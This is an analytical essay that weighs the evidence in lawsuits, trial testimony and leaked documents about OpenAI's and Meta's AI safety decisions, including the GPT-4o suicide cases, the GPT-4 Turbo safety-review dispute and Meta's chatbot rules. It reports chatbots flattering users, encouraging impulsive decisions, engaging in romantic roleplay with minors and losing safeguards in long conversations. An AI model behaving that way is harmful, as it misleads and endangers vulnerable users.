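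Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, repeated the accusation in a state lawsuit in June 2026. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* quotes the state's claim that staff demanded more time and "Altman personally overruled them". The state then cites the preparedness representative's admission that the tests were "squeezed", as the Raine complaint does. Uthmeier's office also accused OpenAI of "suppressing internal safety warnings" in its announcement of the suit, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

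The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) may add little independent support to the families' claims. A state can investigate in ways that a family cannot, and the office says it investigated the matters it alleges. But it claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes every other allegation on information and belief. Its account of Altman's character relies on the New Yorker article of April 2026. Nothing in these statements suggests that Florida found its own witness to a conversation between Altman and the safety team.

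The same accusation appears in a family's lawsuit, in several later suits, in a state's lawsuit and on Fox Business, which attributed it correctly. Each article about a complaint may be fair on its own, but together they can give the impression that several people have confirmed the story. All these versions count as one unsourced allegation, because reporters who cover complaints are reporting what lawyers wrote, and those lawyers had drawn much of their material from news reports.

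### Allegations that rest on documents

The Raines' lawyers have much better evidence for how OpenAI changed its rules on suicide and self-harm. They reproduce the company's 2022 guidelines, which listed self-harm as inappropriate content and required the assistant to refuse with a reply such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced these guidelines with the Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should give distressed users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, and should not "change or quit the conversation".

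OpenAI revised the Model Spec in February 2025. According to Edelson PC, the revision removed suicide and self-harm from the list of disallowed content and placed the relevant instructions under the heading "Take extra care in risky situations". The new version still prohibited the assistant from encouraging or enabling self-harm. Anyone can compare the two texts, so the dispute is less about what OpenAI changed than about whether the changes were reckless or a reasonable attempt to avoid abandoning people in distress.

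The lawyers sometimes claim more than their documents support. They write that the 2022 rule required ChatGPT to refuse "any discussion" of suicide, but the text they reproduce covers only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The Carrier case is also evidence against their reading. In March 2024, while the old guidelines still applied, Alice Carrier asked ChatGPT how to deal with suicidal thoughts. According to Tech Justice Law, it advised her to contact someone she trusted, call a helpline, consider therapy and make a safety plan.

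A second document is the system card for GPT-5, a later model, which OpenAI published in August 2025 with scores for GPT-4o as a comparison. GPT-4o passed 100 per cent of the tests on instructions for self-harm when testers asked a single harmful question at a time, but 73.5 per cent when the conversation had several rounds. Edelson PC argues that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o mainly with single questions, although it designed the model for long conversations.

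The lower score is strong evidence of a weakness in GPT-4o, and it bears more directly on Adam's death than the Preparedness tests do. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew in May 2024, because the company published the result 15 months later and the lawyers write only that the card "suggests" how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o earlier. The two tests' questions may also have differed in difficulty, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. Brooks's lawyers copied the argument and wrote that "this contrast" exposed a defect, but they gave only one of the two scores, omitting the 73.5 per cent.

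On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and said it had learned this "over time". The Raines' lawyers conclude that OpenAI either discovered the problem during the hurried tests and launched GPT-4o anyway, or learned of it in the months after the launch, but they do not claim to know which.

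Because the documents are public, readers can also correct the lawyers' mistakes. OpenAI reported that about 0.07 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that is 560,000 people, the figure in Brooks's complaint. In the Lines complaint, Tech Justice Law calculated about 800,000 from the same numbers. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the sentence about Altman in this way.

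The documents support the plaintiffs' claims about design, but none of this evidence shows that an employee raised a safety objection or that anyone overruled one. A Model Spec records the rule that OpenAI adopted, but not any argument over whether to adopt it. The Raines also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages. If so, the company's systems held information about the danger he was in, but the flags don't show that an employee warned an executive. A support agent's email to Brooks acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards", but the agent was responding to harm that had already happened.

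### What can happen to an inside source

Some complaints do rely on an inside source, and these can fail too. In *City of Livonia Employees' Retirement System v. Boeing*, investors accused Boeing of hiding problems with its 787 Dreamliner before the plane's first flight. Their early complaint lacked detail, so their lawyers added a confidential source, described as a Boeing engineer with direct knowledge of failed tests. The judge initially let the case proceed. When Boeing's lawyers questioned the man under oath, he denied almost everything the complaint attributed to him. He had worked for a contractor, never for Boeing.

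The allegations had looked detailed and well sourced until someone questioned the source. The investors' lawyers had never spoken to him and had relied on an investigator, who had acknowledged that she could not verify what he told her. In 2013 the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the dismissal of the suit and told the lower court to consider penalties for the lawyers.

A retraction can also be unreliable. In a similar suit against the defence company Lockheed Martin, several confidential witnesses disowned statements that the investors' lawyers had attributed to them. After hearing their testimony, Judge Jed Rakoff thought that investigators had lured witnesses into stating guesses as facts, and that witnesses had then felt pressure to deny things they had said. An OpenAI employee with valuable shares or a confidentiality agreement might feel similar pressure.

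These two cases cannot show how often such allegations fail, because courts dismiss many suits, and companies settle many others, before anyone questions the witness under oath. They do show why it helps to describe a source. Boeing could find the man and ask him what he knew. The Raines' lawyers describe no witness to the exchange between Altman and the safety team, so OpenAI has nobody in particular to question about it.

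A more recent group of lawsuits, over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, makes an accusation that would be easier to check. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigations team reviewed the suspect's conversations in June 2025. The team allegedly found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended that OpenAI alert the police, but the company's global affairs team overruled it.

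This dispute was about a report to the police, not a launch, and no court has tested the allegation yet. But the plaintiffs identify the team that raised the concern, the wording of its assessment, the month and the team that rejected its advice. Lawyers can ask OpenAI for the recommendation and the reply. The sentence about GPT-4o names Altman but leaves out who asked him for more time, when they asked and what he answered.

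### OpenAI's defence and the state of the cases

OpenAI responded to the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death, argued that he had misused the product in breach of its terms, and said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. These arguments are mainly about who or what was responsible for his death, so a jury could accept or reject them without deciding whether Altman had refused his safety team more time.

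Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that California's Judicial Council has since ordered many of the GPT-4o suits, filed in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties, to be coordinated. One court in San Francisco will handle them as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). The order rests on a finding that the cases raise common questions and are complex enough to manage together, and it does not endorse any of the plaintiffs' claims.

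Coordinating the cases could make the accusation against Altman easier to test, because one set of answers could serve many of them. In discovery, the plaintiffs can ask for the messages between the safety teams, Murati and Altman in April and May 2024, and question all of them under oath. A message in which Altman refused a request for more time would be far better evidence for the accusation than another complaint. If the full record showed that only Murati refused, or that nobody asked for more time, that would be strong evidence against it.

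There is little sign that the plaintiffs had obtained such a message by the summer of 2026. The Lines complaint cites an article from 12 June 2026, so his lawyers completed it after that date, when the Raine case was almost ten months old. They based their account of OpenAI's leaders on news articles, including reports of testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit, and cited no internal document about the GPT-4o schedule, though they would have had every reason to use one. However, a court order could have kept discovery material confidential, and lawyers in one case do not always have access to the evidence in another.

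On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) describes the suits as a coordinated effort. The states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and of misleading consumers about its safety. Some also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI is aligned with human values.

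The states planned these eight suits together and make similar accusations, so the suits should not count as separate confirmations of anything that happened inside OpenAI. Xinhua does not mention the claim that Altman overruled his safety team. The states may not need that claim, because they could use OpenAI's own tests and public statements to show that it misled consumers about risks it knew of, whether or not an employee had objected to a launch.

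OpenAI's reply did not discuss its launch decisions either, but its silence on the GPT-4o schedule is not an admission. The company pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and conceded that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

The cases may also end before a court examines that schedule. Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the states sued after Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety. A similar settlement with OpenAI could bring the plaintiffs money and lead to changes in ChatGPT without making public the messages that would show whether Altman overruled anyone.

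## Sworn testimony and trial exhibits

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, has produced sworn testimony about the company's safety reviews. Musk accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. Launch decisions were a side issue, but Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was untrustworthy, and several of their examples concerned the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the joint body with Microsoft that reviewed risky releases. In the most important example, Mira Murati testified that Altman had given her a false reason for skipping a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, but also that she had made sure the review took place.

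### What a trial adds to an account

The threat of a perjury charge deters lying, but witnesses in this case could still misremember events from two or more years earlier. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave a deposition on 1 October 2025 about a memo he had written against Altman in 2023. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he could not recall when another director had asked him to prepare it, or say for certain whether he had shown the final version to Murati.

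Cross-examination is especially useful when a witness repeats what someone else said. The repeated statement is hearsay if a lawyer offers it to prove that its content is true. American courts restrict hearsay because nobody can question the original speaker, but the rules exempt statements by an opposing party and, usually, statements by its employees about their work. Jurors could therefore hear from Murati what Altman and OpenAI's chief lawyer had told her. A judge who admits such testimony lets jurors consider it but does not rule on whether it is accurate.

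A lawsuit also forces people to hand over documents they wrote for other purposes. The exhibits included Sutskever's 52-page memo, Brockman's private journal, and texts between Altman and Murati from the weekend after Altman was dismissed. But lawyers may miss a document if they don't ask for it. At the end of Sutskever's deposition, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, complained that he had never received a second memo, about Brockman. Sutskever's lawyer replied that Molo's team had known about the memo and never requested it.

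Both sides also choose what the public and the jury see. Before the trial, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence but only parts of the depositions, according to *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). Musk's lawyers played recorded extracts in which Murati and the former director Tasha McCauley criticised Altman's honesty. OpenAI's lawyers later played testimony from the same two witnesses to show that the company's leaders had thought they needed huge outside investment, according to The American Bazaar (2026). The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told jurors to treat depositions like live testimony, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Even so, someone who watches a clip can't tell whether the witness qualified an answer a minute later.

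### Four versions of the GPT-4 Turbo dispute

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, less than two weeks before the board dismissed Altman. On 6 May 2026 jurors watched a video deposition in which Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, and she answered "No."

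Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, quotes her as saying that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing." She testified that, as a precaution, she then made sure the DSB reviewed the model. Peters does not name the model, but *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo, citing the New Yorker. Sutskever's deposition supports this, because a lawyer asked him about "the Turbo matter" while discussing the part of his memo about Altman, Kwon and the DSB.

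McCauley's deposition gives the board's side. A lawyer asked her whether one reason for dismissing Altman was his "misrepresentation" that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety board review. She said yes, adding that "we saw screenshots to that effect." The lawyer chose the word "misrepresentation", and McCauley's answer suggests that she learned of the conversation from documents rather than hearing Altman say it. The lawyer did not ask in this exchange whether the model had in fact skipped the review.

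Molo went further than either woman. The day after the jury watched Murati's deposition, he questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert on nonprofit governance for Musk's side. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra.

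| Person | What Altman said about the lawyers | Whether the DSB reviewed the model | How the person knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murati | That they had ruled out a review; Kwon told her something different | Yes, she made sure of it | Spoke to both men |
| Sutskever | That Altman lied to Murati about Kwon's opinion | Did not know | Murati and her screenshots |
| McCauley | That he misrepresented their advice | Not asked in the published exchange | Screenshots |
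| Molo | That he falsely said no review was needed | No | A lawyer's premise, not evidence |

Murati, Sutskever and McCauley agree that Altman misreported the lawyers' advice, although Sutskever and McCauley heard neither conversation. Murati and Molo differ on whether the review took place, and Murati's account is much stronger. She testified under oath about something she had done herself, while Molo was asking an expert to assume a set of facts. Gonzalez Rogers later reminded jurors that lawyers' questions and statements are not facts.

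Both versions could be partly true if the DSB reviewed the model only after its release. Press reports of Murati's testimony give neither the date nor the result of the review, so the board's records would be the best way to settle this. Without them, it is reasonable to accept that a review took place, but not that it was thorough or early enough to affect the launch.

### What Altman answered

Altman testified on 12 May. He told his own lawyer he felt bad about "misunderstandings" with the former directors and said, "I was not trying to deceive the Board." Molo then listed four witnesses who had accused him of lying or misleading people: Sutskever, Murati, McCauley and Helen Toner. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman said he wasn't aware of what they had said but did not agree with it. He blamed his dismissal on miscommunication and a breakdown of trust.

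These are general denials. In the main news reports of his testimony, Altman does not say what he told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo or what Kwon had told him. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, came closest to a specific defence at Sutskever's deposition, when she asked Sutskever whether he knew if GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB and if Altman had supported or opposed that review. Her questions aren't evidence, but they suggest that OpenAI was preparing to argue that the review had happened and perhaps that Altman had never tried to prevent it.

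Murati cannot fully answer that argument, because she knew what each man told her but not what Kwon had said to Altman. Kwon may have given Altman a vaguer answer, or changed his mind before she asked. She described the difference between the two accounts as "misalignment", a milder word than "lie". Her testimony is therefore good evidence that Altman's statement was wrong, but weaker evidence that he knew it was wrong. Kwon's account of the conversation would help more than any other testimony, but the main reports of the trial do not include one.

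There are reasons to believe Murati's account of her own part. She had made the accusation by November 2023, when she still worked for Altman and had no rival company to promote, though she now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, and could benefit if OpenAI suffered. She also wanted him to stay on as chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her statement that the review took place makes the story less damaging to him, though it also reflects well on her.

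If Murati's account is right, her objection to skipping the review was resolved, because the review went ahead. Nobody in this episode is known to have told Altman that GPT-4 Turbo was too dangerous to launch, or to have asked him for a delay that he refused. The best-attested attempt to avoid a safety review at OpenAI may therefore be one that a colleague stopped. Altman may also not have been trying to get around the board, and may simply have passed on bad information.

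Altman's motive is equally uncertain. One trial exhibit, a list of complaints about his management that Murati wrote on 30 September 2022, does contain evidence of commercial pressure. She wrote that the company's main goal was $100 million in revenue and that, in Altman's view, "it didn't matter how we got to this number", as Field (2026) reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Musk's lawyers said in a filing that Microsoft had made that sum a condition of its next $10 billion investment. But Murati wrote the list more than a year before GPT-4 Turbo, and it is evidence of how she thought Altman ran the company rather than why he spoke to her about the DSB.

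### How much of the case came from Murati

Sutskever's memo makes the accusation look better supported than it is. He wrote it for the three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, who had asked him for screenshots to back up what he had been telling them. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he titled one section "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB." Sutskever testified that Murati had supplied all the screenshots in that section and "most or all" of those in the memo.

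Eddy then asked the witness what he had done to check the story. He said he had never spoken to Kwon about it and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had thought at the time that he knew, but said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

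The memo therefore can't count as independent evidence of the Turbo episode. McCauley's answer probably can't either, since the screenshots she mentioned were most likely the ones in the memo. The same accusation appears in Murati's testimony, Sutskever's memo and McCauley's deposition, but all three probably rest on one account.

However, a screenshot can be good evidence regardless of who supplied it. A screenshot of a message from Altman about the lawyers' advice would prove what he wrote without relying on Murati's memory, while one showing only Murati describing the conversation to a colleague would prove that she complained at the time. The published questions and answers do not show which kind these were.

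Another claim in the memo shows how a rumour can gain authority as people repeat it. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Under questioning, he said he had heard this from Murati, who was describing a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever had not checked with Lightcap, so the claim was at least third-hand when it appeared in the memo. Toner had received the memo, but she may have had other sources for her disputed podcast remark about Y Combinator.

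Sutskever had some first-hand knowledge. He testified that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. But he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year, and the directors had asked him for supporting evidence, not for a balanced account. He suggested in the memo that the directors speak to several people, including Bob McGrew, the head of research. Sutskever did not know whether they had, and he called the process "rushed".

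The same caution applies to the number of people who criticised Altman. DW reported that Molo cited seven former OpenAI officials who had called Altman untrustworthy. Some of them were drawing on their own dealings with him, so their testimony about his general honesty deserves weight. But the case about GPT-4 Turbo depends on Murati's account and whatever her screenshots show.

### What the directors added

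McCauley's deposition is most useful as a sworn list of the board's reasons. A lawyer asked her about six incidents one at a time, and she agreed that each had contributed to the board's concerns. Three involved the DSB: the claim that it had approved three features of GPT-4, the unreviewed test in India, and GPT-4 Turbo. The others were Altman's failure to tell the board about the release of ChatGPT, the stalled search for a director with expertise in AI safety, and a false statement that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board.

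Her answers support Toner's earlier public statements on several points, though both women had attended the same meetings and seen the same memo. Her answers also fit the law firm WilmerHale's finding that the board acted because of a loss of trust, not fear of a product. As the lawyer described them, all three DSB incidents were about what Altman had said or not said. Toner said in her own deposition that there was "no one single cause" but a "pattern of behavior" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

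Toner also testified about the search for a safety expert. The directors had considered four AI safety researchers: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. She agreed that Altman had dragged his feet, and said that he generally proposed people with commercial start-up backgrounds. A safety expert might have helped the board notice a skipped review, but a preference for business experience is common among chief executives and may have had nothing to do with safety.

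Shivon Zilis, who was an OpenAI director when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, also testified at the trial. She said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication." Her account agrees with Toner's and McCauley's that Altman had not told the directors about the release beforehand. Zilis has strong ties to Musk, since she works for his company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But those ties matter little here, because OpenAI's later directors had already played down the importance of the incident without denying it.

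### What cross-examination changed

Hostile questioning affected Sutskever's evidence most clearly. He had asserted in writing that Altman lied about the DSB, but under questioning he admitted that he had not known this. Other witnesses conceded less, but their concessions also limit what readers can conclude from their evidence.

Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related". She said she had wanted him to lead clearly and not undermine her ability to do a very hard job. Press reports don't specify which side's lawyer was questioning her, and they differ on what her answer covered. Field places it alongside the complaints of September 2022, while Peters treats the DSB episode as an example of the same problem. In either case, Murati was objecting to how Altman dealt with his executives. She is not reported to have said that GPT-4 Turbo was unsafe, or that Altman generally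 put users at risk.

Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified for Musk about the test in India and the company's drift from research towards products. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own company, xAI, TechCrunch reported. This was awkward for Musk, who had presented himself as the defender of AI safety and had already conceded under questioning that xAI posed a safety risk as a for-profit company. But the comparison doesn't show whether Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the DSB had approved it. Campbell also had inside knowledge of OpenAI but not of xAI, so "speculative" was a fair description of her opinion.

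Altman conceded little. Asked whether he always told the truth, he said that he typically did but had told the occasional lie, according to the Daily Journal. Most people could say the same, so the admission does not help show whether he lied to Murati. He also objected to Molo's paraphrases. When Molo said that McCauley had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying", he replied that he was not aware of it "in those words". Piedmont Exedra's account of McCauley's deposition partly supports his objection, because she was describing what the board had heard about the company's culture, including reports that others were copying Altman's dishonesty.

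### Witnesses with money at stake

OpenAI's witnesses, who also had interests in the case, included Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist. He testified on 13 May about a staff meeting in February 2018 at which Musk announced that he was leaving. Musk wanted to develop AGI quickly at Tesla because he feared that someone else would build it first and misuse it. Achiam said that he had called the plan reckless and that Musk had "snapped and called me a jackass." Colleagues later gave Achiam a trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety." OpenAI's lawyers displayed it in court, but Gonzalez Rogers declined to admit it as evidence.

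Achiam acknowledged under cross-examination that his shares in OpenAI were worth more than $10 million, which gave him a strong financial reason to want Musk to lose. His story is still credible, because dozens of people attended the meeting and any of them could have contradicted him. But he was objecting to a plan for research at another company, years before there was a product to launch. At most, his testimony weakens Musk's claim to have been the more careful of the two founders, and it doesn't help establish what Altman told Murati.

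Sutskever's interests were much larger, and they conflicted. His vested shares were worth about $4 billion in November 2023, according to a text message from Lightcap that Heath found among the exhibits. When Sutskever gave his deposition, he still had a stake, which had risen in value, but his lawyer told him not to say how much it was worth. He also thought that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Despite these ties, he confirmed that he had accused Altman of lying, which could only hurt the company. His admission that he had relied on second-hand knowledge helped OpenAI, but it is easy to believe because it exposed his own failing.

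Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, testified that about 200 people worked on safety there and that, in his experience, the company had not put profit before safety. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, after the launches of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, so he could not contradict Murati about 2023 from his own knowledge. Schizer also had a financial interest, since he charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000. The premise Molo gave him matters more than his fees, because his opinion applies only if the launch was in fact unreviewed.

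News reports can also garble testimony. The American Bazaar reported that Achiam's stake was worth more than $10 million, while KTVU reported more than $50 million. Both could be true, but they leave very different impressions. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) stated that Murati had recalled Musk "creating chaos" among executives, while Khaleej Times and other outlets reported that she was talking about Altman. The second version is almost certainly right, because the remark was part of her complaint that Altman told different people opposite things. The best way to resolve such differences is to check the official transcript or, if it isn't available, to compare accounts from at least two reporters who were in court.

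### A verdict about dates

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the final decision belonged to Judge Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed Musk's claims.

Those claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and they concerned whether OpenAI's leaders had misused a charity that Musk had funded. He had two or three years to sue, depending on the claim. The jurors found that he had missed the deadline, so they did not need to decide whether Altman had betrayed the charity, let alone whether he had lied to Murati. Musk filed the case in 2024, only months after the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, so that finding cannot have been about the dispute.

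Altman won, but the court did not find that he had told the truth about the DSB or that Murati, McCauley or Toner had been wrong. The court also did not endorse their accounts merely by letting jurors hear them. Gonzalez Rogers had said before the trial that the case was partly about whether a jury would believe the witnesses, but the jurors could reach a verdict on Musk's deadline without saying whom they believed about a safety review.

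Musk said he would appeal. An appeal would probably focus on the deadline and how the judge ran the trial, and appeal courts seldom reassess whether witnesses told the truth. If Musk won a new trial, Kwon and Altman could face direct questions about GPT-4 Turbo, and lawyers could ask for the DSB's record of the review.

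## Internal documents and official records

The kind of internal records that could settle the GPT-4 Turbo dispute rarely become public. Companies have released some documents to explain their own mistakes, and others have come out through leaks and lawsuits. Regulators are starting to demand more. In each case somebody chose what to release, which limits what readers can conclude.

### What a document can settle

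A message written before a launch is free of hindsight and preserves its author's exact words, usually with a date. Lawyers could question Ilya Sutskever about the wording of his memo on Altman even though he had forgotten some of the circumstances in which he wrote it.

A document is good evidence of what its author wrote and probably believed, but not of whether the author was right, as Sutskever's second-hand claims showed.

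A single message can mislead even when every word in it is true. Suppose a tester writes that a launch should wait, then a colleague sends her new results and she agrees by phone that the problem is fixed. If only her first message leaks, it looks like an ignored warning, and the phone call has left no record. A message can also hide an overruled objection, as when an email that reads "fine by me" follows a meeting in which a manager told its author to stop objecting.

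In American courts, the rule of completeness partly remedies selective quotation. When one side presents part of a document, the other can insist that the jury also see any other part, or any related document, that fairness requires. Newspaper readers have no such right, so they need to ask who picked the quoted message, what came before it and whether anyone replied.

### OpenAI's review of a sycophantic update

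On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update four days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is the fullest account of what went wrong.

Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation. It also ran safety tests, which could block a launch but mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran A/B tests, giving the update to a small number of users and measuring how they liked it.

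The update did well in automated tests and the user trial, but some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users in the trial had responded well, and a week later it called that decision "the wrong call".

This goes further than anything OpenAI has said about the original launch of GPT-4o, because the company confirms that it knew of the misgivings and went ahead. It is much less clear that the misgivings amounted to a safety objection. The testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI does not say that any of them asked it to wait. Finding a chatbot's manner odd is not necessarily a warning that it could hurt people, so OpenAI may have overruled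 a safety objection or merely discounted a vague impression. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) took the harsher view, writing that OpenAI had let its automated evaluations and A/B tests "overrule those vibe checks".

OpenAI left out most of what an outsider would need to choose between these readings. It did not name the person who made the decision, say how many testers had doubts or quote what they wrote. Because it used "we" throughout, readers can't tell whether the decision-maker read the testers' comments or heard a one-line summary. It also did not say whether a deadline or a rival's product influenced the decision.

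OpenAI wrote that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and that researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, yet it had no pre-release test for sycophancy. OpenAI also does not say whether anyone proposed such a test and a manager turned it down. This omission may matter more, because a rejected proposal would be a clearer case of an overruled objection than the testers' unease.

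OpenAI had reasons to publish. Anyone using ChatGPT could see the flattery, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from earlier that week, put the number of weekly users at 500 million, so silence would have hidden very little. A detailed explanation could restore some trust, and it let OpenAI describe the failure as a weakness in its tests rather than one person's bad decision. But the admission about the testers was also likely to help anyone who sued, which makes it easy to believe. The details that make the mistake look understandable, such as the description of the testers' remarks as "subjective", call for more caution.

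The review also dates from a week after the release, when OpenAI knew what had gone wrong, rather than from the time of the decision. In it, OpenAI said that "looking back" the testers' comments "were hinting at something important". The testers' original notes might be more or less alarming than that.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the evidence was only qualitative. If it has kept that promise, a similar remark by a tester should now receive a formal, recorded answer.

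### Meta's guidelines and messages

In August 2025 Reuters obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could say. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them.

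Meta's confirmation shows that the rule existed. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". That is harder to accept because, according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the company's chief ethicist. They may not have read every example in such a long document. Without earlier drafts, outsiders can't tell whether reviewers missed the passages or someone defended them against criticism.

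Senator Hawley (2025) demanded every draft, marked-up version and final version of Meta's chatbot rules in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*. He said he intended to learn who had approved the rules and how long they had applied. Like OpenAI's Model Spec, the finished rules leave out the argument behind them.

Some of that argument became public five months later through a lawsuit. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram and obtained internal emails and messages in discovery. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes those that became public in January 2026. They concern Meta's companion chatbots, released in early 2024, which could engage in romantic and sexual roleplay.

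| Date | Writer | Content | How the writer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy | Opposed letting adults have romantic chatbots that portray minors | His own view |
| In reply | Antigone Davis, head of global safety | Agreed that safety staff should push to block them | Her own view |
| February 2024 | Employee, name redacted | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted to block such chatbots, and explicit chats with at least younger teenagers | Relayed his view |
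| 20 February 2024 | Author of a meeting summary | Zuckerberg wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" and racier conversation for adults | Not stated |
| March 2024 | Two employees | Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls | One cited the leaders of the generative AI group |
| Not stated | Nick Clegg, then head of global policy | Thought the approach to sexualised companions unwise | His own view |

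Torrez's office argued that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected the advice of its safety staff. Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking" and said that even the documents it chose showed Zuckerberg ordering limits on explicit chats with younger users and on romantic characters under 18. Each side can cite a real message because the staff had made more than one request.

Sinha and Davis wanted to stop adults from creating romantic characters who were minors. If the February message is accurate, Zuckerberg agreed, which resolved their objection, at least formally. Staff also wanted parents to be able to turn the chatbots off, but he reportedly refused, which would mean he overruled them. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* covers both issues and is closer to the messages than the Reuters headline.

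The evidence about Zuckerberg is second-hand. Reuters noted that the documents cited in the filing include nothing he wrote. On parental controls, an employee wrote that the generative AI group's leaders had "pushed back stating Mark decision", so the employee was repeating what those leaders said about Zuckerberg. Managers sometimes invoke the chief executive to end an argument. An email from Zuckerberg, or testimony from one of those leaders, would be much stronger evidence. The March messages may also have been sent after the release, in which case the staff were asking for a change to a product already in use.

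Later events came close to what Sinha had warned about. The Wall Street Journal found in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots included sexualised characters who were minors. But if Zuckerberg had ordered a ban 14 months earlier, the failure was in enforcing it. Stone conceded in August 2025 that Meta enforced its chatbot policies inconsistently. In January 2026 Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions while it built a new version.

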